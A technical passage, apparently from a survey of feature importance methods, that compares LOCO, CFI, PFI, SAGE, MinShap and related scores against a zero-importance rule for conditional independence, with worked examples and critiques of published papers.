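In this example, LOCO, CFI and PFI are zero exactly when they should be. Conditional SAGE, which averages a feature's contributions to many sets of features, is nonzero for A, B and D when it should be zero. The related scores marginal SAGE and MinShap are correctly zero for those three features, but they are also zero for S, which should have a nonzero score.

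### LOCO, CFI and the total Sobol index

For a model f and a loss L, the two scores that condition on all the other features are

LOCO_j = E[L(Y, f_-j(X_-j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

CFI_j = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_-j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

Here f_-j is the model refitted without X_j, and X̃_j is X_j redrawn from its distribution given the other features.

Under squared error, the optimal predictor is m(X), the expected value of Y given all the features. The total Sobol index, which comes from the study of how sensitive a computer model's output is to its inputs, is

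E[Var(m(X) | X_-j)].

It measures how much the best prediction still varies once all the other features are fixed.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues give seven expressions for this index. In their theorem, the first is written as E[Var(Y | X_-j)], which cannot be right; Y should be m(X). As written, it measures all the error that remains without X_j, including noise that no feature could predict, so it would give A a score of 0.5 instead of 0 in the six-feature example. Their proof uses m(X), so the error does not affect the other six expressions.

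To see why the three scores agree, fix the other features and let X_j vary. The prediction m(X) then varies around an average, and that average is the best prediction without X_j. LOCO replaces m(X) with the average, so the expected squared error rises by the variance of m(X). CFI replaces m(X) with a second, independent draw from the same distribution. Two independent draws differ by twice the variance in expected squared distance, so

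LOCO = total Sobol index = ½ CFI.

Averaging the predictions from n redraws before computing the error gives (1 + 1/n) times the variance, so the factor of 2 applies only to a single redraw.

CFI and LOCO differ when the models are not optimal. Ewald and colleagues show that a nonzero CFI implies conditional dependence for any model, however badly fitted. If X_j is conditionally independent of Y, the redrawn value has the same joint distribution with Y and the other features as the original value, so no model can do better on one than on the other. With a suboptimal model, LOCO can be nonzero even under conditional independence, as in the earlier example where removing a redundant square made a linear model worse.

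CFI's score for a redundant feature goes to zero if either the model has learned to ignore the feature or X̃_j is drawn from the right distribution, which the analyst usually has to estimate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this double robustness. They also find that refitting makes LOCO noisier. In an experiment on the bike rental data, they added an artificial redundant feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the original features, and the LOCO estimates varied widely and were often not zero.

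### The choice of loss

The total Sobol index involves only m(X), so like any score based on squared error it misses a feature that changes only the spread of Y. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, catches it. With optimal predictors, LOCO under log loss equals the conditional mutual information,

I(Y; X_j | X_-j) = E[log P(Y | X) − log P(Y | X_-j)].

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, which is conditional independence.

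In a simplified version of the train delays, the train arrives 1 minute before or after its average time on calm days and 3 minutes before or after on stormy days, with all four cases equally likely. The best single guess is the average time whatever the weather, so the expected squared error is 5 with or without a weather report. If the forecaster must instead give probabilities, the actual arrival time gets a probability of ½ with the weather report and ¼ without it. Removing the report raises the expected log loss from log 2 to log 4, so its importance is log 2, or about 0.69.

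In the six-feature example, the two losses give zero importance to the same features. For jointly normal variables, the conditional mutual information is half the logarithm of the error without the feature divided by the error with it, which gives 0.09 for P and 0.14 for C and S.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that their framework leaves out features that affect only the variance of the outcome. They argue that someone using a machine learning model to study a relationship cannot detect such effects, because the model does not capture them. This is true of models that output a single number, but a model that outputs a mean and a spread, or a full set of probabilities, can capture them.

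They also list classification accuracy among the losses under which LOCO obeys the rule. The earlier barometer example contradicts this, since the barometer is informative but does not make the best forecast more accurate. For a yes-or-no outcome, LOCO does obey the rule under squared error on the predicted probability, because that probability determines the whole distribution.

### Why Shapley values reward redundant features

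Let v(T) be the amount by which a set of features T reduces the expected loss, compared with the best constant prediction. The contribution of X_j to T is v(T with X_j) − v(T). LOCO is the contribution of X_j when T contains all the other features. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average contribution of X_j over all orders of adding the features. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) is the global importance score based on the Shapley value, and its conditional version uses the best prediction from each set of features.

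Reyero Lobo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two normal features that have a correlation of 0.6, where the outcome Y is a multiple of X_0 and X_1 plays no part. If all variables are scaled to have variance 1, X_1 explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance of Y when it is added first and nothing when it is added after X_0. The Shapley value averages over these two orders, so X_1 gets 0.18 and X_0 gets the remaining 0.82. Larger samples would not change this, because 0.18 is the true value of the score.

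The problem is worse in the six-feature example, where the redundant features D, B and A all score higher than S, which is in the Markov blanket. An analyst who kept the top three features by conditional SAGE would choose P, C and D and get a prediction error of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for P, C and S.

Ewald and colleagues prove that, under log loss and with an optimal model, conditional SAGE is zero exactly when X_j is independent of Y given every subset of the other features. In the terms of John and colleagues, it is positive for weakly relevant features as well as strongly relevant ones. This suits an analyst who wants correlated features to share the credit, but it answers a different question from the zero-importance rule. (Reyero Lobo and colleagues say that a zero requires the feature to be independent of all the other features too. That is too strict, since two correlated columns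 of pure noise both score zero.)

Marginal SAGE uses the model trained on all the features. To evaluate a set of features, it averages out the others as if they were unrelated to those in the set. A feature that the optimal predictor ignores adds nothing to any set, so its score is zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues state that marginal SAGE obeys the rule in full, but they prove only this half of it.

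S is a counterexample to the other half. Subtracting S/2 from the prediction only adds noise if C is not yet in the set, so the error rises by ¼. If C is already there, the subtraction corrects the prediction and the error falls by ¼. C comes before S in half of the orders, so the average change in error is zero.

### MinShap

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average in the Shapley value with a minimum, so a feature's score is its smallest contribution to any set of other features. One of those sets contains all the other features, so with optimal predictors MinShap never exceeds LOCO and never gives a positive score to a feature that is conditionally independent of the target given the others. In the paper's example, a chain X_1 → X_2 → X_3 → Y in which each variable adds independent noise of variance 1, X_1 and X_2 add nothing once X_3 is known. The Shapley values of the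 three features are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, while their MinShap scores are 0, 0 and 1.

However, MinShap can miss features. Zheng and Raskutti prove that it has the same zeros as LOCO under null monotonicity, which requires that a feature that contributes nothing to a set also contribute nothing to any larger set. S violates this condition. It contributes nothing to the empty set but 0.45 once C is known, so its MinShap is zero.

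To guarantee null monotonicity, Zheng and Raskutti assume that faithfulness holds and that the outcome does not affect any feature. The second assumption is natural when forecasting from earlier measurements, but it fails when diagnosing a disease from symptoms, which the disease causes.

Even these assumptions do not guarantee null monotonicity. In the graph X_j → X_k ← X_l → Y, the outcome Y affects nothing and is independent of X_j. But X_k is a collider, so conditioning on X_k alone makes X_j and Y dependent. Zheng and Raskutti's proof covers only colliders that Y itself points to, so it omits this case.

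Their conclusion about the zeros still holds with log loss if every variable is measured. An outcome without effects has only its parents in its Markov blanket, and under faithfulness a parent depends on the outcome given any set of other features. The conclusion can fail if some variables are hidden. Suppose X_l is hidden, X_k = X_j + X_l and Y = X_l + noise, where X_j, X_l and the noise are independent with variance 1. Subtracting X_j from X_k gives X_l exactly. Without X_j, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.5, so LOCO is 0.5, but MinShap is 0 because X_j alone doesn't help predict Y.

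So at the population level, MinShap can at best reproduce the zeros of LOCO. The reason to use it has to be its performance in finite samples. Zheng and Raskutti expect that using many conditioning sets makes selection more stable, and they report that MinShap compared well with LOCO in their simulations.

Shi and Zhao (2026) point out in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection* that an estimated MinShap score also needs a cutoff. They avoid this cutoff by calling a set of features acceptable if a model trained on it reaches, say, 95% of the full model's performance. They label a feature harmful if adding it makes some acceptable set unacceptable. Adding a feature never makes an optimal predictor worse, so the label can only detect flaws in fitted models, such as overfitting, and does not test conditional independence.

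It can still be useful for pruning. On Madelon, a benchmark with mostly irrelevant features, Shi and Zhao removed 44 of 100 features on average, and the AUC (a measure of how well a model separates two classes) rose from 0.788 to 0.792. Removing the same number of features with the lowest MinShap gave 0.786, and removing them at random gave 0.714.

### The dispute over PFI

Ewald and colleagues argue that permutation feature importance (PFI) relates to marginal dependence and so cannot show whether a feature is conditionally dependent on the outcome. But Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that PFI satisfies the zero-importance rule for the optimal predictor, given additive noise and a strictly convex loss such as squared error.

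The marginal reading is wrong for the optimal predictor. In the six-feature example, it fails for both D and S. When G is empty, the conditions under which Ewald and colleagues read a zero RFI as independence also apply to PFI. But Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that under those conditions a zero score also implies conditional independence.

The case against PFI is stronger for fitted models. In the five-feature simulation by Ewald and colleagues, Y depends on X_4 and X_5. X_1 is unrelated to Y, and X_2 is a copy of X_1 with added noise of standard deviation 0.001. They trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions on 7,000 of the 10,000 rows, and the fitted model contained the term 0.36x_1 − 0.36x_2.

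On real data this term is almost zero because the two features are almost equal. Shuffling X_1 makes them differ and adds about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to the squared error, which is 25 times the model's original test error of 0.0103. X_1 and X_2 therefore count as important under PFI. CFI redraws X_1 close to X_2, so the term adds less than a millionth to the squared error.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that this is an estimation problem. They say linear regression is not consistent under perfect correlation, and that the simulation breaks their assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others. But X_2 is not an exact copy, so the assumption holds, and the regression estimates would converge to the correct coefficients of zero as the sample grows.

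With 7,000 rows, the coefficient of X_1 has a standard error of about 1.2, so 0.36 is a mild case. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 100 million rows. The theorem about the optimal predictor is correct here, but it is little help to an analyst with a realistic sample.

### The optimal predictor where no data occur

If X_2 is an exact copy of X_1, more data do not help. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, Y is independent of both features and the model is f(x) = x_1 − x_2. It predicts 0 for every case that can occur, which is the best possible prediction, yet X_1 has a PFI of 2. The model c(x_1 − x_2) is just as good for any number c, and its PFI is 2c². The optimal predictors differ only at points with x_1 ≠ x_2, where no data occur, but PFI depends on their predictions at those points.

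Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude exact copies, but the same problem can arise without them. Let X_1 be uniform between 0 and 1, let X_2 be X_1 plus an independent error between −0.1 and 0.1, and let Y be X_2 plus noise. Neither feature determines the other, and X_1 is redundant given X_2. All the data lie in the band where the features differ by at most 0.1, but after shuffling X_1, about 81% of the points lie outside it. An optimal predictor must equal x_2 inside the band but can take any value outside it, so the PFI of X_1 could be zero or very large.

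Hooker, Mentch and Zhou warned in 2021 that shuffling forces models to extrapolate in this way. Reyero Lobo and colleagues agree in general, but argue that extrapolation does not matter for redundant features, because a model that has converged to the optimal predictor ignores them. This does not follow in the band example, because a model with low error on real data must ignore X_1 inside the band but can still depend on it outside. A linear regression that ignores X_1 inside the band would ignore it everywhere, but a more flexible model might not.

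The claim that PFI obeys the rule must therefore also assume that every combination of values that shuffling produces is possible in the data. Jointly normal features satisfy this assumption unless one is an exact combination of the others, which is why PFI does well in the six-feature example.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues computed PFI for more than a dozen types of model on simulated data with correlations of up to 0.9. Redundant features generally had negligible scores, but they had small positive scores in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models in some highly correlated settings. In the main simulation, with 5,000 rows and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring features, PFI was close to zero for the irrelevant features. Blesch and colleagues, however, found that a redundant feature had importance in forests trained on 200 rows. PFI seems fairly safe with plenty of data and moderate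 correlations, but unsafe when one feature is nearly a copy of another.

The disagreement is again partly about what the score should describe. The paper on *xplainfi* distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and to the process that generated the data. PFI correctly describes the fitted regression, but it is ambiguous for someone studying the process, because a positive value may reflect either conditional dependence or only an unnecessary term in the model. CFI removes this ambiguity if the analyst can sample X_j accurately given the other features.

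### The other results of the five-feature simulation

The result for X_3 supports Reyero Lobo and colleagues. X_3 causes X_4 and so is associated with Y, which means a score of marginal importance should detect it. PFI did not, presumably because the models relied on X_4 instead. Leave one covariate in (LOCI), which compares a model using only X_j with a constant prediction, correctly identified X_3, X_4 and X_5.

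Ewald and colleagues report that CFI and LOCO correctly identified X_5 alone as conditionally associated with Y, but they overlook the small positive score of X_4. Their chart shows each score relative to the largest, so the bar for X_4 should be about 1% as long as the bar for X_5 and hard to distinguish from zero by eye.

Scaling scores to the largest one can make a feature in the Markov blanket look redundant even when a test would easily detect its effect. Dropping X_4 roughly triples the prediction error, from 0.01 to 0.03. With 3,000 test rows, that increase is about 19 standard errors.

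### Ten simulated mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues compared a dozen scores on ten mechanisms with 18 features each. Twelve features are always independent noise, and the other six follow the structure in the table. They generated seven data sets per mechanism at each of three sample sizes, 50, 500 and 5,000. The table's last column shows the result of the zero-importance rule when conditioning on all the other features.

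| Mechanism | What determines Y | Which of the six should score zero |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | the sum of six independent features | none |
| D2 | the sum of their squares | none |
| D3 | the products of three pairs | none |
| D4 | whether the signs within each pair match | none |
| D5 | three features, each with a noisy proxy | the proxies |
| D6 | six hidden variables, measured with noise | none |
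| D7 | the last feature in each of two chains of three | the first two in each chain |
| D8 | the averages of three near-identical pairs | none, strictly speaking |
| D9 | the squares of three features, each with a noisy copy of its square | the copies |
| D10 | three features that set the mean and three that set the spread | none |

Conditional SAGE did worse than every other method on the chains of D7, where it gave importance to the earlier features. MinShap used the same sets of features but gave the earlier features no importance.

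On D3 and D4, however, MinShap gave every feature a score of zero. Neither feature in a pair helps predict the mean of Y without the other, so each feature's smallest contribution is zero. In D4 this would happen with any loss, because each feature alone is independent of Y. In the version of D3 with a continuous outcome, a single feature changes the spread of Y, so log loss could in principle have detected that feature's effect.

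MinShap also gave every feature zero on D5, this time because of estimation error. The three true features have small but positive scores at the population level, since each has a close proxy. The minimum of many noisy estimates tends to lie below the true minimum, and here it fell to zero.

LOCO found the squared effects in D2 but failed on D3 and D4, even though its population score is positive for all six features. The boosted trees used for the refits did not learn the interactions well enough.

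D9 is a simulated version of the earlier example with a redundant square. Raskutti and colleagues deliberately allowed only linear predictors in D9, so the copies had positive importance when measured by prediction error. LOCO with squared error also does not detect the three spread features in D10.

PFI did well on D2, D3, D4 and D9, but Raskutti and colleagues computed it on the true function rather than a fitted model. This removes the errors at the centre of the PFI dispute, so the results provide little evidence of how PFI behaves in practice.

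In D8, Raskutti and colleagues count one member of each pair as conditionally irrelevant and criticize PFI for giving it a high score. But the copies are not exact, and both members enter the formula for Y with a weight of 1.5. If the noise in the copy has a small variance δ², the LOCO score under squared error is 2.25δ² for the copy and 2.25δ²/(1 + δ²) for the original. These are almost equal, and the copy's is slightly larger. Under the rule, both should have small positive scores, so there is no reason to call only one of them irrelevant. LOCO gave little importance to either, but its scores for the noise features were of similar size, so they did not distinguish the pairs from noise.

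Real data with many correlated features can produce the same problem. Raskutti and colleagues also analysed 461 tumours, each with 300 molecular measurements, to find out which measurements distinguish two types of cancer. Half of the measurements had a correlation of at least 0.72 with at least one other measurement. MinShap gave all 300 a score of zero, even though a random forest told the two types apart with an AUC of 0.77.

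## Objections to the rule and rival definitions of an unimportant feature

MinShap's zeros on the tumour data might be a failure of estimation, but critics of the zero-importance rule hold that it gives wrong answers even when every score is exact. When the conditioning set contains all the other features, the rule gives positive scores to co-parents, which may have no association with the outcome, and to effects of the outcome, which cannot change the outcome. It gives zero to duplicated features and to causes that act only through another measured feature.

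### Suppressors

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, a requirement they call the statistical association property. S, the co-parent in the six-feature example, is independent of Y, so giving it a positive score violates this property. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor because a model can use it to suppress noise in another feature.

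Their main example comes from a 2014 paper by Haufe and others, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out many scores for it. It has two features:

- Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability
- X_1 = Y + η_1
- X_2 = η_2

The noise terms η_1 and η_2 are normal, with standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c. X_1 could be blood pressure and X_2 age. In an illustration by Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so knowing a patient's age makes it easier to judge whether a reading is unusually high.

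The best rule predicts the sign of

X_1 − c(s_1/s_2)X_2.

The second term is the best guess of η_1 from X_2. Subtracting it cuts the noise variance from s_1² to s_1²(1 − c²). The accuracies below are for s_1² = 0.8, s_2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, values that Wilming and colleagues use in a figure.

| Features used | Accuracy of the best rule |
|---|---|
| X_2 | 50% |
| X_1 | 86.8% |
| X_1 and X_2 | 96.9% |

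The weight on X_2 is −1.01, so the feature with no association gets slightly more weight than the one that carries the signal. Wilming and colleagues note that it can get more than twice as much. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a version without other noise, in which X_1 is the signal plus a disturbance and X_2 is the disturbance alone. The paper treats the resulting weights of 1 and −1 as misleading because they suggest equal contributions.

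A defender of the rule can point out that the error rate in the table rises from 3.1% to 13.2% without X_2, so anyone who wants good predictions should keep measuring it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that a feature independent of the outcome can count as important. They present cases where PFI is positive for such a feature and treat them as evidence that PFI correctly detects conditional dependence.

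Haufe and colleagues agree that removing X_2 makes the predictions worse, but they do not think this settles whether X_2 should count as important. A LOCO score measures how much worse predictions get when a feature is removed, so citing that loss only restates the score. They are concerned about what people conclude from the score. A doctor who reads that age is important may think the disease is more common in older patients, and a scientist may look for a mechanism.

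Audits for discrimination are a harder case. A hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex may be using information the attribute carries about job performance, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence from a test score. In the two-feature example, the best rule's output is independent of X_2 because the subtraction removes everything in X_1 that is related to X_2. The output therefore satisfies demographic parity, a fairness criterion that Raskutti and colleagues interpret as zero marginal importance of the attribute for the prediction. If an auditor saw the large weight on X_2 and had the column deleted, this would create the dependence the auditor wanted to prevent, because the model would have to rely on X_1 alone, which has a correlation of 0.53 with X_2.

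Both sides agree on the probabilities. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which also criticizes scores for highlighting suppressors, states that a suppressor depends on the outcome given the other features. It adds that the practical effect of suppressors on explanations is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. The objection correctly rules out reading a conditional score as a sign of association, but it does not show that X_2 should score zero when the question is which measurements a forecaster needs.

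### What the association requirement costs

Wilming and colleagues show that the Pattern method and FIRM both give X_2 a score of zero. The Pattern method scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, and FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with the feature. PFI and the popular local scores LIME and SHAP give X_2 a nonzero value.

Avoiding suppressors in this way makes redundant features count as important again. For the best linear prediction, a feature's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with Y. In the six-feature example, Pattern therefore gives 3 to C and D, 2 to P and B, 1 to A and 0 to S. Keeping only the top two, C and D, gives a prediction error of 1.2, the same as C alone, while keeping P and C gives an error of 2/3.

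The requirement also rules out features that matter only in combination. Both switches of the stairwell lamp would have to score zero. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that judging features one at a time is not enough. (Their example is Y = X_1 · X_2 with features that are 0 or 1, which does not work, because Y must be 0 whenever X_1 is. It works if the values are −1 and 1, and is then the lamp again.)

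The requirement also applies only at exact independence. If X_2 had a correlation of 0.01 with Y, the requirement would permit any score for it, however large. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors always to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome, and they say it is unclear what score one with some correlation should get.

Martin and Haufe propose to keep combinations and exclude suppressors by using the causal graph. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes:

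glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise.

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast averages 60 and is independent of diabetes. But for a patient with a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is 93% after an intake of 60 and 0.5% after an intake of 110, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, which a careless reader could mistake for a health benefit.

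Their score, cc-Shapley, averages a feature's contributions to different sets T of other features, as the Shapley value does, but defines each contribution as

E[Y | X_j, do(T)] − E[Y | do(T)].

The notation do(T) means setting the features in T to given values instead of observing them. If a doctor fixed a patient's glucose level with an infusion, the level would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, and breakfast would carry no information about diabetes. Breakfast therefore scores zero. The switches still receive credit because setting one by hand leaves the lamp dependent on the other. cc-Shapley therefore violates the statistical association property, which Haufe and colleagues still describe as necessary.

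In the six-feature example, cc-Shapley would give S zero but still credit A, B and D, each of which helps when P or C is missing from the set. The method also requires a causal graph, which the analyst may not have. Blesch and colleagues point to the simpler option of leaving colliders out of the conditioning set. With glucose left out, breakfast has no importance. But a doctor who has just read 140 on the meter still needs to ask about breakfast, and a conditional score reflects that.

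### Low scores for correlated features

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to the treatment of redundancy. For linear models, LOCO equals a feature's squared coefficient times its variance given the other features. They call the squared coefficient the feature's intrinsic importance and the effect of the variance term "correlation distortion". In the near-duplicate example, each feature has a coefficient of ½ but scores only 0.005 when the correlation is 0.99, so a user could easily conclude that the best prediction hardly depends on either feature.

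They propose three axioms for a score:

- It is zero if and only if the best prediction is not a function of X_j.
- It does not depend on how X_j is related to the other features.
- In a linear model it equals the squared coefficient.

The axiom about zeros is equivalent to the zero-importance rule, at least when the noise is additive and no feature is a function of the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore object mainly to the size of LOCO's positive scores, which the rule does not specify.

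*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) defines decorrelated LOCO as the value that LOCO would have if X_j were independent of the other features and the distribution of Y given all the features stayed the same. The 2023 version divides this value by the variance of X_j. In the six-feature example, decorrelated LOCO gives ¼ to each of P, C and S, so the parent no longer scores lowest. It gives zero to A, B and D, as the rule requires.

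Computing the score requires predictions for combinations of values that may never occur, the same problem that affects PFI. Verdinelli and Wasserman demonstrate this with a feature W, an outcome Y = 5W + noise and a second feature equal to 3W² + noise. To treat the two features as independent, the method must combine W = 0 with values of the second feature that occur only when W is far from zero. With 1,000 rows, the estimate was much too low. They describe correcting for correlation as a "Faustian bargain" and recommend a modified LOCO instead:

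E[(m(X) − m_-j(X_-j))²] / E[(X_j − E[X_j | X_-j])²],

where m and m_-j are the best predictions with and without X_j. In a linear model this is again the squared coefficient.

The modified score is ¼ for both near-duplicates at every correlation below 1, and undefined at exactly 1. This is useful to someone who wants to know the coefficients but misleading to someone deciding what to measure, because at a correlation of 0.99 dropping one feature raises the prediction error by only 0.005. The modified score also depends on units, so switching a temperature column from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides it by 3.24 but leaves ordinary LOCO unchanged.

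Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that the decorrelated scores satisfy their minimal axiom, but reply that not every analyst wants to remove the effect of correlation between features. Verdinelli and Wasserman also suggest a compromise that needs no new score. They propose computing LOCO for the feature alone, then recomputing it for a group as the features most correlated with it are added one at a time.

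### Disentangled importance

*Disentangled Feature Importance* departs from the rule itself. It requires a positive score for any feature that carries predictive signal, even if the feature adds nothing to the others. A feature is sure of a zero only if it is both irrelevant given the others and independent of them. The method has three steps:

1. Transform the features into independent latent variables.
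2. Compute the LOCO score of each latent variable.
3. Pass these scores back to the original features, weighted by how strongly each feature varies with each latent variable.

Suppose that X_1 and X_2 are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and that Y = βX_1 + noise. The method's formula for normal features gives X_1 a score of β²(1 − ρ²/2) and X_2 a score of β²ρ²/2. When ρ = 0.6, X_2 gets 18% of the total, the same share as under conditional SAGE.

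Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this inflates the importance of irrelevant features and leads to many false discoveries. They make this objection only to the disentangled score, not to the decorrelated ones. They are right about feature selection, and *Disentangled Feature Importance* agrees that LOCO and CFI are better suited to that task. But the paper aims to show which measured features express the predictive signal, and it warns that a high score does not make a feature indispensable. By that standard, X_2 is not a false discovery, because it carries signal.

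A more serious difficulty is that the score depends on the choice of latent variables. For two exact copies of a feature with variance 1, the paper puts the whole signal into one latent variable and gives each copy a score equal to the whole signal. Under the formula for normal features, each copy's score approaches half the signal as the correlation approaches 1. The paper acknowledges that changing the transformation changes what the score measures, and compares this to changing the loss function. But analysts usually have a reason to prefer one loss function, and it is harder to see a reason to prefer one transformation.

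### Sharing the credit

Advocates of Shapley values have another reason to reward redundant features, which is that the scores should divide up the model's performance fairly. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of sharing a total satisfies four axioms. For features, they are:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total reduction in loss.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores.
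- **Dummy:** a feature that contributes nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one adds two measures of performance, the scores add too.

LOCO scores need not sum to the error reduction that the features achieve together. In the six-feature example they total 0.43, although the features together reduce the error by 2.5. In the example with two lamp switches they total twice the reduction, because removing either switch eliminates the whole reduction.

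Efficiency and symmetry alone contradict the zero-importance rule. If a data set contains only the two temperature columns, symmetry requires their scores to be equal, and efficiency requires the scores to add up to the value of knowing the temperature. Each column must therefore get half of that value, but the rule requires each to get zero.

The better answer depends on what the score is for. If a firm has bought the same column from two suppliers and wants to pay them according to its value, an equal split is more reasonable than LOCO, which would leave both with nothing. If the firm is choosing which subscription to cancel, LOCO is the better guide because it correctly shows that the firm can cancel either one.

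Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that the Shapley axioms, which concern dividing winnings among players, make sense for features. Most subsets of the features give poor models, and they see no reason why performance in those models should affect a feature's importance. They also see no reason why importance should be additive when features interact. Shapley values also don't remove the effect of correlation. If X_1 is the only feature in the formula for Y but the data set contains d identical copies of it, each copy gets 1/d of the credit, so with 100 copies each one looks unimportant.

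They make the reverse complaint that a feature X_1 can have a large Shapley value when it does not appear in the formula but is identical to the features that do. They give the value as γ²d², where γ is the coefficient of each of the other d − 1 features, though an equal split of the signal gives γ²(d − 1)²/d. This complaint is weaker because the formula is not unique when the features are identical, and one could equally write it with X_1 alone.

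Haufe and colleagues' objection to crediting suppressors applies to Shapley values too. The suppressor S has a conditional SAGE score of 0.14 because it contributes to every set that contains C or D.

### Causes and effects

People often want importance scores to show what they could change. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. An applicant might conclude from the scores that raising their salary would get the loan approved, but a higher salary would not necessarily make repayment more likely. In intensive care, analysts have used importance methods to look for treatments that might reduce mortality. But a model can rely on symptoms, and treating a symptom may not affect the disease.

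Raskutti and colleagues define a causal null for this purpose. X_j is causally unimportant if

P(Y | do(X_j = x)) = P(Y | do(X_j = x′))

for all values x and x′. In the six-feature example, only A and P are causally important. The conditional scores are positive for P, C and S, so the two definitions agree about P, B and D and disagree about the other three. The zero for A correctly shows that A has no direct effect relative to the measured features, but it would badly serve a public health agency that could influence only A.

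The causal null also has limitations. In the thermostat example, where two effects cancel, setting the outdoor temperature to any value leaves the distribution of the indoor temperature unchanged. Outdoor temperature is therefore causally unimportant by the definition above, even though it is a direct cause and has a positive conditional score. The causal null is also unsuitable for diagnosis, because every symptom is unimportant under it. Applying it without an experiment requires knowing the causal graph.

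Causal questions about a model are easier to answer because an analyst can set its inputs. According to Wilming and colleagues, Janzing and others argued in 2020 that the conditional version of SHAP is flawed and that SHAP should average over the unconditional distribution of the missing features. As with marginal and conditional SAGE, the unconditional version assigns zero importance to a feature that the model ignores, while the conditional version can assign it a nonzero value because it is correlated with other features.

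The unconditional version does not remove suppressors. In the blood pressure example, it gives age a score proportional to −c(s_1/s_2)X_2, which accurately describes what the model computes. Haufe and colleagues would answer that changing a patient's recorded age changes the prediction without changing the disease. That is also true, but it concerns the effect on the disease, whereas the score describes the effect on the prediction.

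### Four meanings of "unimportant"

Raskutti and colleagues use the term functional null for the strict definition for auditing a model, which requires that the model's output not depend on the feature at any input. They also define a local version, which applies the requirement only to inputs near a given case, and a pointwise version, which requires only a slope of zero at that case. The pointwise version is the weakest. For example, the function x² has a slope of zero at x = 0, but its value changes when x moves away from 0.

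The table compares the functional null with the marginal, conditional and causal nulls. Its last four columns refer to P, C, S and A in the six-feature example. Only the parent is important by all four definitions. The functional row assumes the optimal predictor, whereas a fitted model might use A or ignore P. A co-parent that shares a cause with the outcome would usually have marginal importance too.

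| A feature is unimportant if... | Question | Parent | Child | Co-parent | Distant cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: it is independent of the outcome | Does it help to predict the outcome on its own? | important | important | unimportant | important |
| Conditional: it is independent of the outcome given all the other features | Would the best prediction lose anything without it? | important | important | important | unimportant |
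| Functional: the model's output never depends on it | Does this model use it? | important | important | important | unimportant |
| Causal: setting it to another value leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged | Would changing it change the outcome? | important | unimportant | unimportant | important |

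## Why conditional independence cannot be tested without assumptions

An analyst has only an estimate of a feature's importance score and must decide whether the true score could be zero. If the score obeys the zero-importance rule, this means testing the null hypothesis X_j ⟂ Y | Z, where Z contains the other features.

A test's false alarm rate is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the hypothesis is true, and its power is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when it is false. Analysts usually want to keep the false alarm rate at or below a chosen level α, such as 5%. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time has a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 5%. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that for continuous features, without assumptions about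 the data, no test that keeps its false alarm rate at or below α can have power above α.

### Why shuffling works for marginal independence

Marginal independence is much easier to test. If X_j and Y are independent, shuffling the column of X_j produces a data set that was just as likely to occur as the original. The analyst can compute any measure of association on the real data and on 19 shuffled copies. Under independence, each of the 20 data sets has the same chance of having the highest value. Rejecting independence only when the real data have the highest value therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the sample size and distribution. A badly chosen measure reduces the test's power but doesn't raise the false alarm rate above 5%.

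Shuffling the whole X_j column does not work for testing conditional independence, because it also breaks the link between X_j and Z. If Z is discrete, the analyst can instead shuffle X_j among rows with the same value of Z, as Strobl and colleagues do for their score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this gives a valid test. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that for any discrete Z, some test has a false alarm rate of at most α at every sample size and detects every dependence given enough data.

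### Sparse cells

"Enough data" can mean a very large sample. If Z consists of 20 binary features, it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible values, or cells. A sample of 10,000 rows averages about 0.01 rows per cell. If all cells are equally likely, only about 95 rows share a cell with another row, forming about 48 pairs. The other rows are alone in their cells, so there is nothing to shuffle them with.

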